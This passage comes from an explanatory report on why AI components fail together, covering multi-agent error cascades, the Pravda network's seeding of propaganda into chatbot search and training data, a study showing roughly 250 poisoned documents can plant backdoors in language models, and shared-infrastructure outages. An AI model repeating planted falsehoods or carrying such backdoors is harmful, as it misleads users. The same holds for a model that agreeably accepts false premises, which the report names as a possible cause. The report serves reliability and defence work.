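The quality of the first agent's work still affects how often the second fails. In another test, of 1,901 tasks, the first agent ran on Grok 4.5, a much stronger model, and failed on 1.7% of tasks. The second agent, again on mistral-small-24b, failed on 5.9%, compared with 37.2% when the first agent ran on mistral-small-24b too. Good work from the first agent apparently made up for most of the second agent's weaknesses, so bad work can presumably do harm. The experiment doesn't show how many of the original joint failures came from bad work by the first agent and how many from the model's own weaknesses.

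### Another model, another company

These are the results of the main test for all three choices of second agent:

| | Same model | Smaller Mistral model | Google model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent fails | 39.4% | 39.3% | 37.9% |
| Second agent fails | 37.2% | 50.8% | 36.9% |
| Both fail | 36.3% | 38.2% | 33.1% |
| Both fail, if independent | 14.6% | 19.9% | 14.0% |
| Both fail, as a share of tasks with any failure | 90.0% | 73.6% | 79.4% |
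| Odds ratio | 784 | 131 | 107 |

The odds ratio is the second agent's odds of failing when the first has failed, divided by its odds of failing when the first has succeeded. It would be 1 for independent agents. Using a different model cut the ratio by a factor of six or seven here and by a factor of three to eight in the tests with separate agents. But even the least dependent pair in those tests, which ran on models from different companies, had a ratio of about 18.

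Changing the company as well as the model brought no consistent further reduction. The difference between 131 and 107 could easily be due to chance. The rise in the share in the row above, from 73.6% to 79.4%, is misleading because the smaller Mistral model is weak. It failed alone on 757 tasks, compared with 225 for Google's model, and these extra failures lower the share without making the two agents' failures any less related.

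This is weak evidence against mixing companies, because the experiment used only one model for each condition, and in all three arrangements the odds ratio was slightly lower when the company changed too. The result does agree with Kohli's finding that sharing a company made little difference in a panel of judges.

An agent's value as a backup depends on how often it fails, as well as on the odds ratio. By the same kind of calculation as before, a second copy of the model would have succeeded on 8% of the tasks that the first agent failed, Google's model on 13%, and the smaller Mistral model on 3%. The smaller model's failures depend less on the first agent's, but it fails so often that it would be a worse backup than another copy.

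Some of the overlap between different models' failures probably comes from the tasks. If both agents had failed on the same third of the tasks and independently on the rest, the pair with Google's model would have failed together on 33.6% of tasks, close to the 33.1% measured. The tasks came from six generators, so two kinds of task that most models of this size fail would be enough to produce this figure. The paper's tables combine all six kinds, so they can't confirm this.

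The size of the effect may differ for other models and tasks, since the three main models are mid-sized and the tasks cover only retail and finance. Bhardwaj's company develops the software whose guarantees the paper evaluates, although the researchers fixed their main hypotheses before collecting the results. They chose the odds ratio afterwards, but the measure they had originally planned also shows the strongest dependence between copies of the same model.

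### What separate test results can guarantee

The separate reliabilities of the refund assistant's components put the reliability of the whole chain between 88% and 95%. The range is much wider when components are less reliable. Suppose a task needs four components that each succeed on 75% of tasks. Multiplying gives 31.6%, but the true success rate could be anything from 0%, if each component fails on a different quarter of the tasks, to 75%, if they all fail on the same quarter.

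The lower limit on the system's reliability is zero whenever the average reliability of its *m* required components is at most 1 − 1/*m*. For example, it is zero for a system that requires ten components, each 90% reliable. If any one of the four components were enough, the lower limit would be 75%, the same as the reliability of a single component.

Testing components together narrows the range. Take three required components that each succeed on 60% of tasks, and suppose that each pair succeeds together on 46.5%. The separate rates alone allow anything from 0% to 60%. Now consider only the 60% of tasks on which the first component succeeds. The second succeeds on 46.5 of those 60 percentage points, and so does the third. These two sets of tasks have to fit into 60 points, so they must share at least

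$$46.5 + 46.5 - 60 = 33.0$$

points, and they can share at most 46.5. All three components therefore succeed on between 33.0% and 46.5% of tasks.

For larger groups, software can find the limits by linear programming. It lists every combination of successes and failures (16 for four components) and gives each a share of the tasks. It then searches for the shares that match all the measured rates and make complete success as rare as possible.

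Bhardwaj and colleagues tried this on four agents that used the same model and attempted the same 717 tasks. All four succeeded on the same 53.3% of tasks. The method gave a range of 50.8–55.7% for this figure using the success rates of single agents and pairs. Adding the rates for groups of three narrowed the range to 52.7–53.4%.

Those ranges ignore sampling error. Allowing for it at 95% confidence, the method would guarantee a success rate of only 24.6% from tests of single agents and pairs, or 41.2% if the team also tests groups of three. Counting the tasks on which all four succeeded would guarantee about 50%, so the method is most useful to a team that has tested its components in small groups but has never run the whole system. The guarantee applies only to the same mix of tasks, model versions and arrangement, so the team has to repeat the tests after a model update.

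### Why more data doesn't rescue a wrong assumption

A team could instead fit a standard model of dependence, such as the Gaussian copula that Chen fitted to pairs of language models. In the example with three components, the copula predicts that all three succeed on 39.2% of tasks, although any figure from 33.0% to 46.5% would be consistent with the same data.

The researchers simulated a system whose true figure was 33.0% and used the fitted copula to calculate a lower limit with 95% confidence. The limit should be at or below the true figure in 95% of trials, but this happened in only 36% of trials with 250 simulated tasks each and 1% of trials with 2,000. When the simulated system did follow the copula, the limit was at or below the true figure in 94–96% of trials.

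More data makes the estimate more precise, but it converges to 39.2% instead of the correct 33.0%. This error can't be detected from the success rates for pairs, because they are identical in both cases. With real models, the copula underestimated how often all 67 models in Chen's pool were wrong.

Once the whole system is running, a team can avoid assumptions about its components by recording only whether each task succeeds. Many teams, however, check the results repeatedly and stop testing as soon as the figure looks good enough, which makes an ordinary confidence limit too optimistic. Bhardwaj and colleagues use a method that works like a series of bets against the claim that the system succeeds at most 80% of the time. The stake starts at 1. Each success multiplies it by 1.125, and each failure halves it. If the system is exactly 80% reliable, the average multiplier is

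$$0.8 \times 1.125 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 1$$

The bet is then fair, so the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. A team can check the stake after every task and certify the system once it reaches 20, which takes at least 26 successes. The certificate describes past performance. In one test it remained in force through 340 consecutive failures, so the team would need a separate alarm to detect whether the system had got worse.

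### How errors spread in larger groups

With more agents, an error can take more routes through a system. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted a false statement in groups of agents and tracked how many of them went on to repeat it or rely on it. In their model, an agent that reads a misled colleague's message picks up the error with probability β in each round. An agent that already holds the error drops it with probability δ. If each agent reads *k* others, the error grows at first when

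$$\beta k > \delta$$

In groups where all the agents exchanged messages, the best fit was β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. With these values, an agent that read messages from two misled agents would pick up the error with probability 1 − 0.63² = 60%, and would have only a 2.5% chance per round of dropping it. The error eventually reached 98% of the agents in these groups, 82–92% in groups arranged in layers, and 100% in groups where a central agent connected the others. These shares count misled agents, not wrong final answers.

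Agents can also remove one another's errors. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, scored how much unsupported or incorrect content each agent in a chain produced. Over three agents, the score fell from 0.422 to 0.272, although each handoff slightly reduced the quality of the response. This is consistent with Xie and colleagues' result, because a chain can remove many weak claims and still pass on a convincing one.

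*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a Google-led study, compared single agents with four kinds of agent group on six sets of tasks, including web research, software repair and financial analysis. Each group had the same total computing budget as the single agent.

| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Failure rate relative to a single agent | Error amplification in the agents' records |
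|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Separate agents, outputs joined without checking | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Agents that debate with one another | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Agents under a coordinator | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Coordinator plus direct contact between agents | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The 17.2 estimates the extra work that failures between agents caused, based on the text they produced. It doesn't mean that separate agents failed 17 times as often, since a single agent already failed on 53.4% of tasks and the failure rate couldn't have doubled. The third column, calculated from the average completion rates, shows a much smaller effect, and the paper gives this ratio as about 1.1 to 1.3.

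Error amplification also did not predict success once the researchers accounted for other measures, such as efficiency. That was a weak test, because they gave each arrangement a single amplification value for all six sets of tasks.

The kind of task made a much bigger difference. On financial analysis, agents under a coordinator completed 63.1% of tasks, compared with 34.9% for a single agent, because they could research different parts of a question at the same time. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, separate agents completed 17.0%, compared with 56.8% for a single agent. Those tasks are short sequences in which each step depends on the last, so dividing the budget left each agent with less, with little benefit.

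Many failures come more from how designers organise a group of agents than from the models in it. According to *The Six Sigma Agent*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) labelled more than 1,600 records of agents at work in seven software frameworks, found 14 kinds of failure and concluded that better models alone would not fix them all. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), reporting their findings from just over 200 records, attributes 42% of the failures to unclear or faulty specifications, 37% to poor coordination between agents and 21% to inadequate checking.

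Such lists are better for diagnosing failures than for predicting them. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a designer can't tell from a system's structure which of the 14 kinds of failure the system is most likely to have. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers another classification but covers only discussions that ended in a wrong answer, so it can't show how often the same faults do no harm.

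A group of agents can be built so that no single one is required. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026), agents publish their findings in a shared store, and no agent has an assigned job or waits for another. The researchers added an agent that returned an error message at every step. Seven healthy agents scored 19.4% on a set of research questions with or without it. The faulty agent published nothing, so the test doesn't cover an agent that publishes a convincing false finding, which the healthy agents could then build on.

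## One false source reaching several components

A convincing falsehood can also come from outside the system. A generator may have learned a false claim in training, a retriever may find it through live search, and a verifier may check it against the same page or a copy. The three components then agree on the claim, even if different companies built them. The best-documented example is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish Russian propaganda in bulk.

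### Two routes into a chatbot

The network has about 150 sites in dozens of languages, according to *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. The sites copy their articles from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. They publish about 3.6 million articles a year, yet one English-language site averaged only 955 visitors a month. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, concluded that the network was probably trying to influence AI models rather than human readers, and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

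A chatbot can pick up a claim from these sites when it searches the web to answer a user's question. This can happen soon after publication, and it stops if the search tool drops the site. The claim can also get into training data, because developers take text from large archives of web pages copied by automated programs. The model may later repeat the claim with no link to its source.

A false claim can reach the system through either training data or search, so closing one route does not keep it out. Blocking the sites in search does not remove what the generator and verifier learned in training, and a model with clean training data can still read the false article through search.

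### What the audits measured

In its March 2025 report, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 of the network's false claims. It presented each claim in three forms: a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request designed to produce misinformation. Of the 450 responses, 33.55% repeated the claim, 18.22% gave no useful answer and 48.22% refuted it.

Only 56 responses linked to a Pravda article with a false claim, and some of those refuted it. So at least 95 of the roughly 151 responses that repeated a claim had no such link. Some of these came from the two chatbots that never cite sources, and others may have drawn on different sites with the same story. A chatbot can also accept a question's false premise without having encountered the claim before. Six of the ten chatbots repeated the false claim that Ukraine's president had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's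 social network, when asked why he had done so. Several cited Pravda articles, but the question alone could have prompted the same answer.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025, in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*) found much lower rates. In April 2025 the researchers gave 13 prompts to four chatbots, repeating each prompt four times in each of two countries. Of the 416 responses, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. Only four responses used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

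Alyukov and colleagues attribute the links to data voids, topics with so few reliable sources that a search turns up unreliable ones. Three of their prompts were about claims that major news outlets had debunked, and none of the 96 responses to those prompts linked to Pravda. All 34 links appeared in responses to the ten prompts about narrower claims.

This is good evidence that the network hadn't taken over search results in general. It's weak evidence about training, because a model that learned a claim in training can repeat it without a link. The false answers and the links also came mostly from different chatbots. By the study's percentages, Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers, and Copilot gave nearly all the links.

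Every component that searches for a topic in a data void finds the same few pages, so the void is a common cause of failure whether or not someone filled it on purpose.

The gap between 33% and 5% has several possible explanations. A third of NewsGuard's prompts were attempts to get misinformation, and NewsGuard counted a repeated claim as misinformation even if the chatbot urged caution. Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. They also tested fewer chatbots and used some different claims. They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, without which we can't tell how much each difference contributed. Their sample is smaller than it looks, because three of the four chatbots nearly always gave the same kind of answer when a prompt was repeated.

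NewsGuard published later results in *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) and *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). It also worked on a test with the US broadcaster NPR, which described it in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026).

| Test | Chatbots | False claims | Result | Route the result points to |
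|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 10 | 15 spread by Pravda | 34% repeated, 18% no answer | Search, for answers that link to Pravda |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 4 | 13 prompts on pro-Kremlin claims | 5% supported | Search, for answers that link to Pravda |
| NewsGuard, May 2025 | 10 | Spread by Pravda | 24% repeated or no answer | Neither |
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | 10 | In the news | 35% repeated | Possibly search, given the change since 2024 |
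| NewsGuard, January 2026 | 11 | 10 in the news | Over 28% repeated | Neither |
| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | 6 | 15 spread by Russia, China or Iran | About 25% not refuted | Probably search, because the claims were recent |

The rows don't form a trend, because the claims and the scoring changed. The May figure of 24%, for example, includes missing answers, so the comparable March figure is 52%.

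In August 2024 the chatbots repeated false claims 18% of the time and gave no answer 31% of the time. A year later those figures were 35% and zero, a change NewsGuard attributes to live search. If the remaining responses were refutations, these also rose, from 51% to 65%. Search apparently replaced missing answers with both good and bad ones, and the missing answers had at least been easy to recognize as failures.

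The claims in the July 2026 test first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, so many were probably too new to be in the models' training data. Chatbots left a false claim wholly unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did, though the AI summaries above those results did worse.

In another 2026 audit, NewsGuard asked Anthropic's Claude about pro-Kremlin falsehoods as an ordinary user might. Claude repeated 15% of them and cited Russian state-affiliated media every time. Those citations are stronger evidence than a failure rate alone that the falsehoods came through search, but a citation doesn't prove that the cited page supplied the claim. NPR mentions a study from Washington University in St. Louis in which about one in nine claims in Google's AI summaries had no support in the cited sources.

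### From web pages to training data

*Pravda in the pipeline* (DFRLab, 2026), from the US think tank Atlantic Council, looked for the Pravda network in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training. By November 2025 the archive held about 40,000 pages from the English-language Pravda site, up from 37 a year earlier. A single monthly crawl contains about two billion pages, so this is at most one page in 50,000. These pages could still be a large share of the archive's pages about an obscure claim.

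A page in the archive may never reach a model, because developers filter the text first. The researchers looked for signs of training by giving Llama 3.1 405B the opening sentence of an article and checking whether it could continue word for word. The model's training data ended in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed. But it reproduced, almost verbatim, a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times.

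The same method recovered nothing from another Russian propaganda site, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages. DFRLab expects the Pravda pages to "almost certainly skew future LLM responses". That seems too confident given the negative result.

DFRLab also cites evidence that a few documents can be enough to affect a model. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The number of malicious documents needed, which DFRLab gives as about 250, hardly changed with model size, although the largest model's training set was about 43 times the smallest one's. A larger training set therefore offers less protection than one might expect, and the same few documents could affect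 models of very different sizes.

The study doesn't show that 250 Pravda articles would change a chatbot's answers about Ukraine. It tested backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a model shows only when it meets a particular trigger. A false news claim, unlike a backdoor, competes with accurate reports about the same event in the training data. The researchers also controlled what went into training, whereas a propagandist's pages have to get past a developer's filters, and 13 billion parameters is small for a current model.

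In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of propaganda more directly. They further trained separate copies of Llama 2 13b, each on one of three sets of Chinese documents: government-scripted news articles, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, and a random sample of other Chinese web text. They asked each copy about China's leaders and institutions.

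After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original model nearly 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. If the training had no effect, the figure would be 50%. The other two training sets also made answers more favourable, but by less. Asked whether China is an autocracy, the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered no, while the version trained on the same amount of other web text answered yes.

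Only the added text differed, so the experiment is strong evidence that training data can change a model's answers. But Waight and colleagues measured political slant rather than factual errors. They also looked at each model separately, so the experiment doesn't show how often two models trained on the same propaganda would make the same mistake.

### Does sharing data make models fail together?

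To answer that, researchers have to vary whether models share data and count their joint failures. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, did this for systems that make decisions about people. Their concern was that an applicant might be rejected by every employer because all the employers used similar screening software. They divided the rate at which all the models fail the same person by the rate expected if failures were independent:

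$$H = \frac{P(\text{all models fail})}{P(\text{model 1 fails})\times\dots\times P(\text{model } k \text{ fails})}$$

The numerator of *H* is the co-failure rate. *H* is 1 when failures are independent, and a higher value means that failures affect the same people more often than they would by chance. For the refund assistant's two retrievers, which share an index, *H* is about 6.

The highest possible ratio depends on how often the models fail. Two models that each fail 5% of the time can have a ratio as high as 20, but two that each fail 40% of the time can't exceed 2.5. Weak models can therefore have a low ratio even when their failures overlap almost completely.

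Sharing training data reliably raised the ratio on three algorithmic fairness datasets. The effect was generally larger for individuals than for racial groups, so comparing average results by group could miss much of it.

Sharing a base model had mixed effects. Bommasani and colleagues adapted CLIP, a model for images, and RoBERTa, a model for text, to various tasks. Failures overlapped more when the researchers kept the base model fixed and trained only a simple layer on top than when they adjusted the whole model. The dependence between two products with the same base model can therefore vary with how their developers adapted it. These experiments used much older and simpler models than today's chatbots, so they support the general mechanism better than any particular estimate for current systems.

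Suppose two chatbots are each wrong on 20% of questions and both wrong on 12%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 4%. If the developers retrained the chatbots on separate data, changing nothing else, and both were then wrong on 9%, shared data would account for three of the eight extra percentage points and other causes for the remaining five. An outside researcher who tests only the finished chatbots sees the 12% but can't tell how much of it comes from shared data.

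Each rival explanation calls for its own test:

| Possible cause of joint errors | Test |
|---|---|
| Shared training data | Train by the same method on separate data |
| Similar training methods | Train on the same data by different methods |
| Hard questions | Compare models trained on separate data, which should still fail on the same questions |
| Ambiguous wording | Rewrite the questions and ask again |
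| Wrong answer keys | Have other experts check the reference answers |

The chatbot audits do not rule out several of these causes. Developers train many chatbots to be agreeable, so several models might accept a false premise because of similar training, even if they had never seen the claim. An audit could control for this by asking about invented claims that have never appeared online. If chatbots accepted these as often as the Pravda network's claims, the network would explain little of the failure rate. None of the audits in the table used such a control.

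NewsGuard's fact checks, which serve as the reference in both its own audits and NPR's, could also contain errors. Such errors are unlikely to explain most of the failures, since claims such as the Truth Social ban are easy to check, but a second group of fact-checkers would help with ambiguous cases.

Models can also inherit errors from one another when developers train a small model on answers written by a larger one, called the teacher. If the teacher writes that a drug is safe in pregnancy when it isn't, the small model may learn the mistake even though no web page contains it. Cleaning the web archive wouldn't remove the error, and the teacher would be a poor verifier for the small model because it has the same error. To measure this, researchers could train two copies of a small model, each on a different teacher's answers, then check whether each copy repeats its own teacher's mistakes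 more often than the other teacher's.

Researchers usually can't test whether a shared false source caused commercial models' errors, because companies don't disclose their training sets. Even when two chatbots have different brand names, a high correlation between their errors could come from web pages in both training sets, one model's outputs in the other's training data, or difficult questions.

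Waight and colleagues asked the same model the same question in two languages, which rules out differences between models as an explanation. Nine people compared GPT-3.5's answers about China without knowing which language each came from, and found the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to the government in 75.3% of cases. On other subjects the figure was about 50%. The result suggests that Chinese-language training text influenced the answers. It doesn't show which texts were responsible, and Waight and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how closely their Llama experiment resembles commercial training.

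The same researchers tested whether commercial models had memorised phrases distinctive of Chinese state media. Given the first half of a phrase, the models completed it 3–10% of the time. In a follow-up, Messing, a co-author of the paper, found that newer models did so substantially more often. Several companies' models have therefore probably trained on the same material, but a model can memorise a phrase without making an error because of it.

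### What different evidence can repair

A verifier that counts sources will overestimate the support for a claim if the sources copy one another. Suppose a news outlet would report a claim 80% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false. Each independent report then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by eight. A claim with a 10% chance of being true rises to 98% after three independent reports. If the three reports are copies of one article, they should count as one report, which raises the chance only to 47%.

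Blocking known sites removes some copies. The Decoder reported that Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites directly in March 2025 but switched to the network's posts on the Russian social platform VK. The block must have been incomplete, because Alyukov and colleagues still found Copilot linking to the sites in late April. NewsGuard notes that the network keeps adding domains and that the stories remain available from the state media it copies.

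The claims also spread to sites that nobody would want to block. Wikipedia contributors have cited Pravda sites as sources, according to DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*. A verifier that checks an answer against Wikipedia may therefore read the network's material second-hand. Similarly, Waight and colleagues found that only 12% of the documents matching Chinese state media in a large open training set came from a known government or news domain.

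Developers can filter archives before training, which DFRLab recommends, but they can't easily remove a claim from a finished model. Live search can sometimes compensate by supplying an accurate report. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert whom NPR interviewed, has seen chatbots find the only refutation of a conspiracy theory when that refutation was in Turkish. He also recommends asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again, which in his experience usually improves the answer.

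Neither method helps much when no reliable account exists. In a working paper that NPR also describes, Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. A second search then returns the same pages, and a verifier should report that it can't confirm the claim.

A verifier is most useful when it can consult a record that the propagandist doesn't control. In NPR's test, Meta AI attributed a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. Pro-Russian sites had spread a video that imitated the magazine's reporting. A web search for the story would have turned up more copies, but a search of *Le Point*'s own archive would have shown that the original didn't exist.

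## Cloud outages and backup model providers

Components can also fail together because they run on the same infrastructure. Most AI applications call a language model over the internet from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and they stop working when that provider is down. The obvious backup is a second provider. Outages are usually easy to notice, but the backup helps only if the application can switch to it and the same problem hasn't taken down both providers.

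### Thirteen minutes or nine hours

In early September 2026, Anthropic's API (the interface through which other companies' software calls its models) had an official availability of 99.5% over the previous 90 days, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*. At that rate, a provider is down for about 44 hours a year. If a second provider is equally reliable and fails independently, the two are down together for only

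$$0.005^2 \times 8760 \text{ hours} = 0.22 \text{ hours} \approx 13 \text{ minutes}$$

If both providers depend on one network that is down 0.1% of the time, and this accounts for a fifth of each provider's downtime, then under the beta-factor model both are down at once for 8.9 hours a year. That is about 40 times as long as if their failures were independent, even though each provider's total downtime is the same.

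Two providers can share more than a network. Suppose the refund assistant uses one provider and keeps another as a backup. Both providers may rent machines in the same cloud region, a group of data centres in one area. The shop's staff may sign in to both through one login service. The shop may also run a gateway, software that receives every request and sends it to one of the providers. If the assistant needs the network, the region, the login service and the gateway, and each is down 0.1% of the time, at different times, the assistant is down for about 35 hours a year whichever provider it uses.

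Providers' own figures may be too favourable. Notebookcheck found OpenAI's coding tool Codex listed at 100% on 4 September 2026, although OpenAI had logged raised error rates for it the day before.

### Cloudflare, November 2025

Cloudflare carries traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks and unwanted bots. On 18 November 2025, its network returned error pages for about three hours. dbaplus Community's *Why Did Cloudflare's Global Outage Happen on Nov 18 2025?* lists ChatGPT among the services the outage crippled. An outage like this can stop users from reaching a provider's models even when the models are running normally.

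Cloudflare (2025) traces the outage to a change in database permissions. Every five minutes, a database query produced a file listing the features, or measurable traits, that a machine-learning model uses to tell bots from people. After the change, the query also returned duplicate entries. The list grew past 200 features, the traffic software's limit, and the software crashed.

Cloudflare sent each new file to every machine in its network, so having many machines gave no protection. At first, good and bad files alternated because only part of the database had received the change, and the network kept recovering and failing. Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, happened to go down at the same time. Engineers suspected an attack and didn't stop the bad files until three hours after the first errors.

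Cloudflare was running two versions of its traffic software, and both read the flawed file. The new version returned error pages. The old one showed no errors but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so sites that block bots could have turned away real people.

The outage also caused widespread login failures at companies that use Cloudflare to control access to their internal applications. Most customers couldn't log in to Cloudflare's own dashboard either, so they couldn't use it to route their traffic around the failed network.

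The three-hour outage used up more than a third of the yearly downtime assumed for the shared network in the example. Cloudflare called it the company's worst outage since 2019. Another followed on 5 December, according to ThousandEyes, which monitors networks.

### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

The outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) on 19–20 October 2025 lasted more than 14 hours and began in a component that AWS had built with backups. It started in the Northern Virginia region with DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on. Software looks up DynamoDB's address in the domain name system (DNS). AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that three independent programs kept the address records up to date, each in a separate group of data centres, so that any one could do the job alone.

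One of the three programs that updated DynamoDB's address record was running unusually late and still applying an old set of addresses. A second program applied the newest set and began deleting old ones. Just then, the late program overwrote the newest addresses with its old ones, which the second program deleted. This left the record empty, and none of the three programs could repair it. A single program could not have caused this conflict, so the redundancy helped cause the outage.

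The outage also affected other regions. Some customers couldn't sign in to AWS's console outside Northern Virginia. Customers of Redshift, a data-analysis service, couldn't run queries with one type of login anywhere in the world, because Redshift looked up those users in Northern Virginia. An application with a complete copy of its data in another region could still have depended on Northern Virginia for its logins. But customers who kept their DynamoDB tables in several regions could still reach the copies outside Northern Virginia, though updates to and from that region were delayed.

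### ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, September 2026

Three competing chatbots failed on the morning of 3 September 2026. The times and explanations below come from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*.

| Service | Main disruption (Pacific Time) | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | About 6:25 to 9:16 | An infrastructure issue |
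| Grok | About 6:30 to 10:05 | An outage at SpaceXAI's computing centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT | 7:43 to 8:17, with more errors later | A routing error |

The Claude and Grok outages may have had a common cause. They began within minutes of each other, and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Anthropic rents all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis. But according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026), Anthropic had not said whether its outage was related. Bug's *SpaceX iznajmio Anthropicu cijeli Colossus 1*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Grok now uses Colossus 2 and 3, more than ten miles from Colossus 1. A common cause would therefore probably be something the sites share, such as a power supply or a network link.

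The Memphis outage doesn't explain ChatGPT's failure. ITPro mentions speculation that people who couldn't reach Claude or Grok overloaded ChatGPT. The timing only partly fits this, because OpenAI fixed its routing error while the other two services were still failing. Extra users could still have contributed to ChatGPT's later errors.

Providers can also fail at the same time by coincidence. If two independent providers are each down 0.5% of the time, in three-hour outages, their outages should overlap about once every seven years. Smaller incidents coincide far more often because they are more common. OpenAI alone logged 55 in July and August 2026. A single morning when all three providers have problems is therefore weak evidence that they share a hidden dependency.

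Whatever the cause, customers saw OpenAI's and Anthropic's services fail together, according to Duke University's *AI* (2026), a log of service problems. International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports* reported that Cursor, a coding tool that offers models from several providers, also had problems, which it blamed on Grok and Claude. Google confirmed no general outage of Gemini, so Gemini would have been a better backup that day.

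### How often outages overlap

In *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025) collected the outage records that OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI had published up to August 2024. They saw no correlation between providers' outages and concluded that users can keep one provider as a backup for another.

Their counts for the two main chatbots don't fit that conclusion very well. Claude had an outage on 29 days, and ChatGPT had one on seven of them, or 24%. ChatGPT had outages on about 11% of all days, so if the two failed independently, they would be expected to share about three outage days, and the chance of seven or more would be about 4%. OpenAI's API, which matters more to developers, had outages on three of Claude's 29 days, close to the two expected. All these numbers are small, and two outages on the same day may be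 hours apart.

Some of the overlap probably comes from demand. Both companies had more incidents on weekdays, and incidents peaked between 8:00 and 16:00 Pacific Time. If all the downtime of the two 99.5% providers fell within those 40 hours of the week but was otherwise independent, they would be down together for 55 minutes a year instead of 13.

A second product from the same company is a much worse backup than one from another company. When one of Anthropic's services had an outage, each of the others also had one that day more than 80% of the time. Anthropic and Character.AI both used Google's cloud but had no outage days in common. Chance alone would have produced only about two, so this is weak evidence that sharing a cloud was safe.

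Most serious failures inside a provider affect only one endpoint, an address where a deployed model receives requests. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) studied 156 serious incidents in a Microsoft service that runs AI models, from April to June 2025. About 60% began in the inference engine, the software that loads and runs a model, mostly because requests timed out or the engine ran out of resources. Only six incidents affected more than one endpoint, so a customer with a second endpoint could often have kept working without changing its provider or model. However, the sample includes no incidents from the two most severe classes on Microsoft's scale, so it may miss the outages that affect many endpoints at once.

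Redirecting traffic was the first effective fix in only seven incidents. That count doesn't show that redirecting rarely works, because the study counted one fix per incident and 75 incidents needed nothing beyond monitoring. The detection rate is more worrying, since automatic monitoring caught just 74% of the incidents before customers reported them. If a backup took over for only that share of a provider's 44 hours of downtime, more than 11 hours would remain.

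### Why the switch can fail

Switching also takes time. If those 44 hours come in three-hour outages and the application needs ten minutes to switch each time, it's down for nearly two and a half hours a year, about eleven times the 13 minutes in the simple calculation, even if the two providers share nothing.

The backup may not process the application's requests correctly, because developers adjust prompts to suit one model and providers use different formats for tool calls. If the original model gives the refund tool amounts in euros and the backup gives them in cents, the application could refund customers a hundred times too much even though the switch succeeded. Even within Microsoft's service, missing or wrong headers (technical details attached to a request) caused about 20 of the 156 incidents.

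A weaker backup replaces a visible outage with errors that are harder to see. Suppose the assistant handles 100 refunds an hour, and the backup model gets 20% of them wrong, compared with 5% for the main model. Over 44 hours, the backup would make 880 mistakes instead of 220, so asking customers to wait might be better.

A backup provider can also run out of capacity. When ChatGPT and Claude went down in June 2024, a surge of requests put the AI search service Perplexity over capacity, according to Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown*. If a failed provider has nine times as many users as its rival, and the rival has room for 20% more users, the rival will be full once about 2% of the failed provider's users have switched.

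Retries increase the load further. If the user's app, the gateway and the provider's software library each try a failing call four times, one request can turn into 64 calls. Circuit breakers reduce the number of retries, but retries can still overload a system after engineers have fixed the original fault. At Cloudflare, a backlog of logins and retries overwhelmed the dashboard after traffic had recovered. At AWS, the software that manages physical servers had to renew its connection to each one after DynamoDB came back. There were so many servers that attempts expired before the software could finish them, and it queued them again. Engineers had no established procedure for this and eventually limited incoming work and restarted machines.

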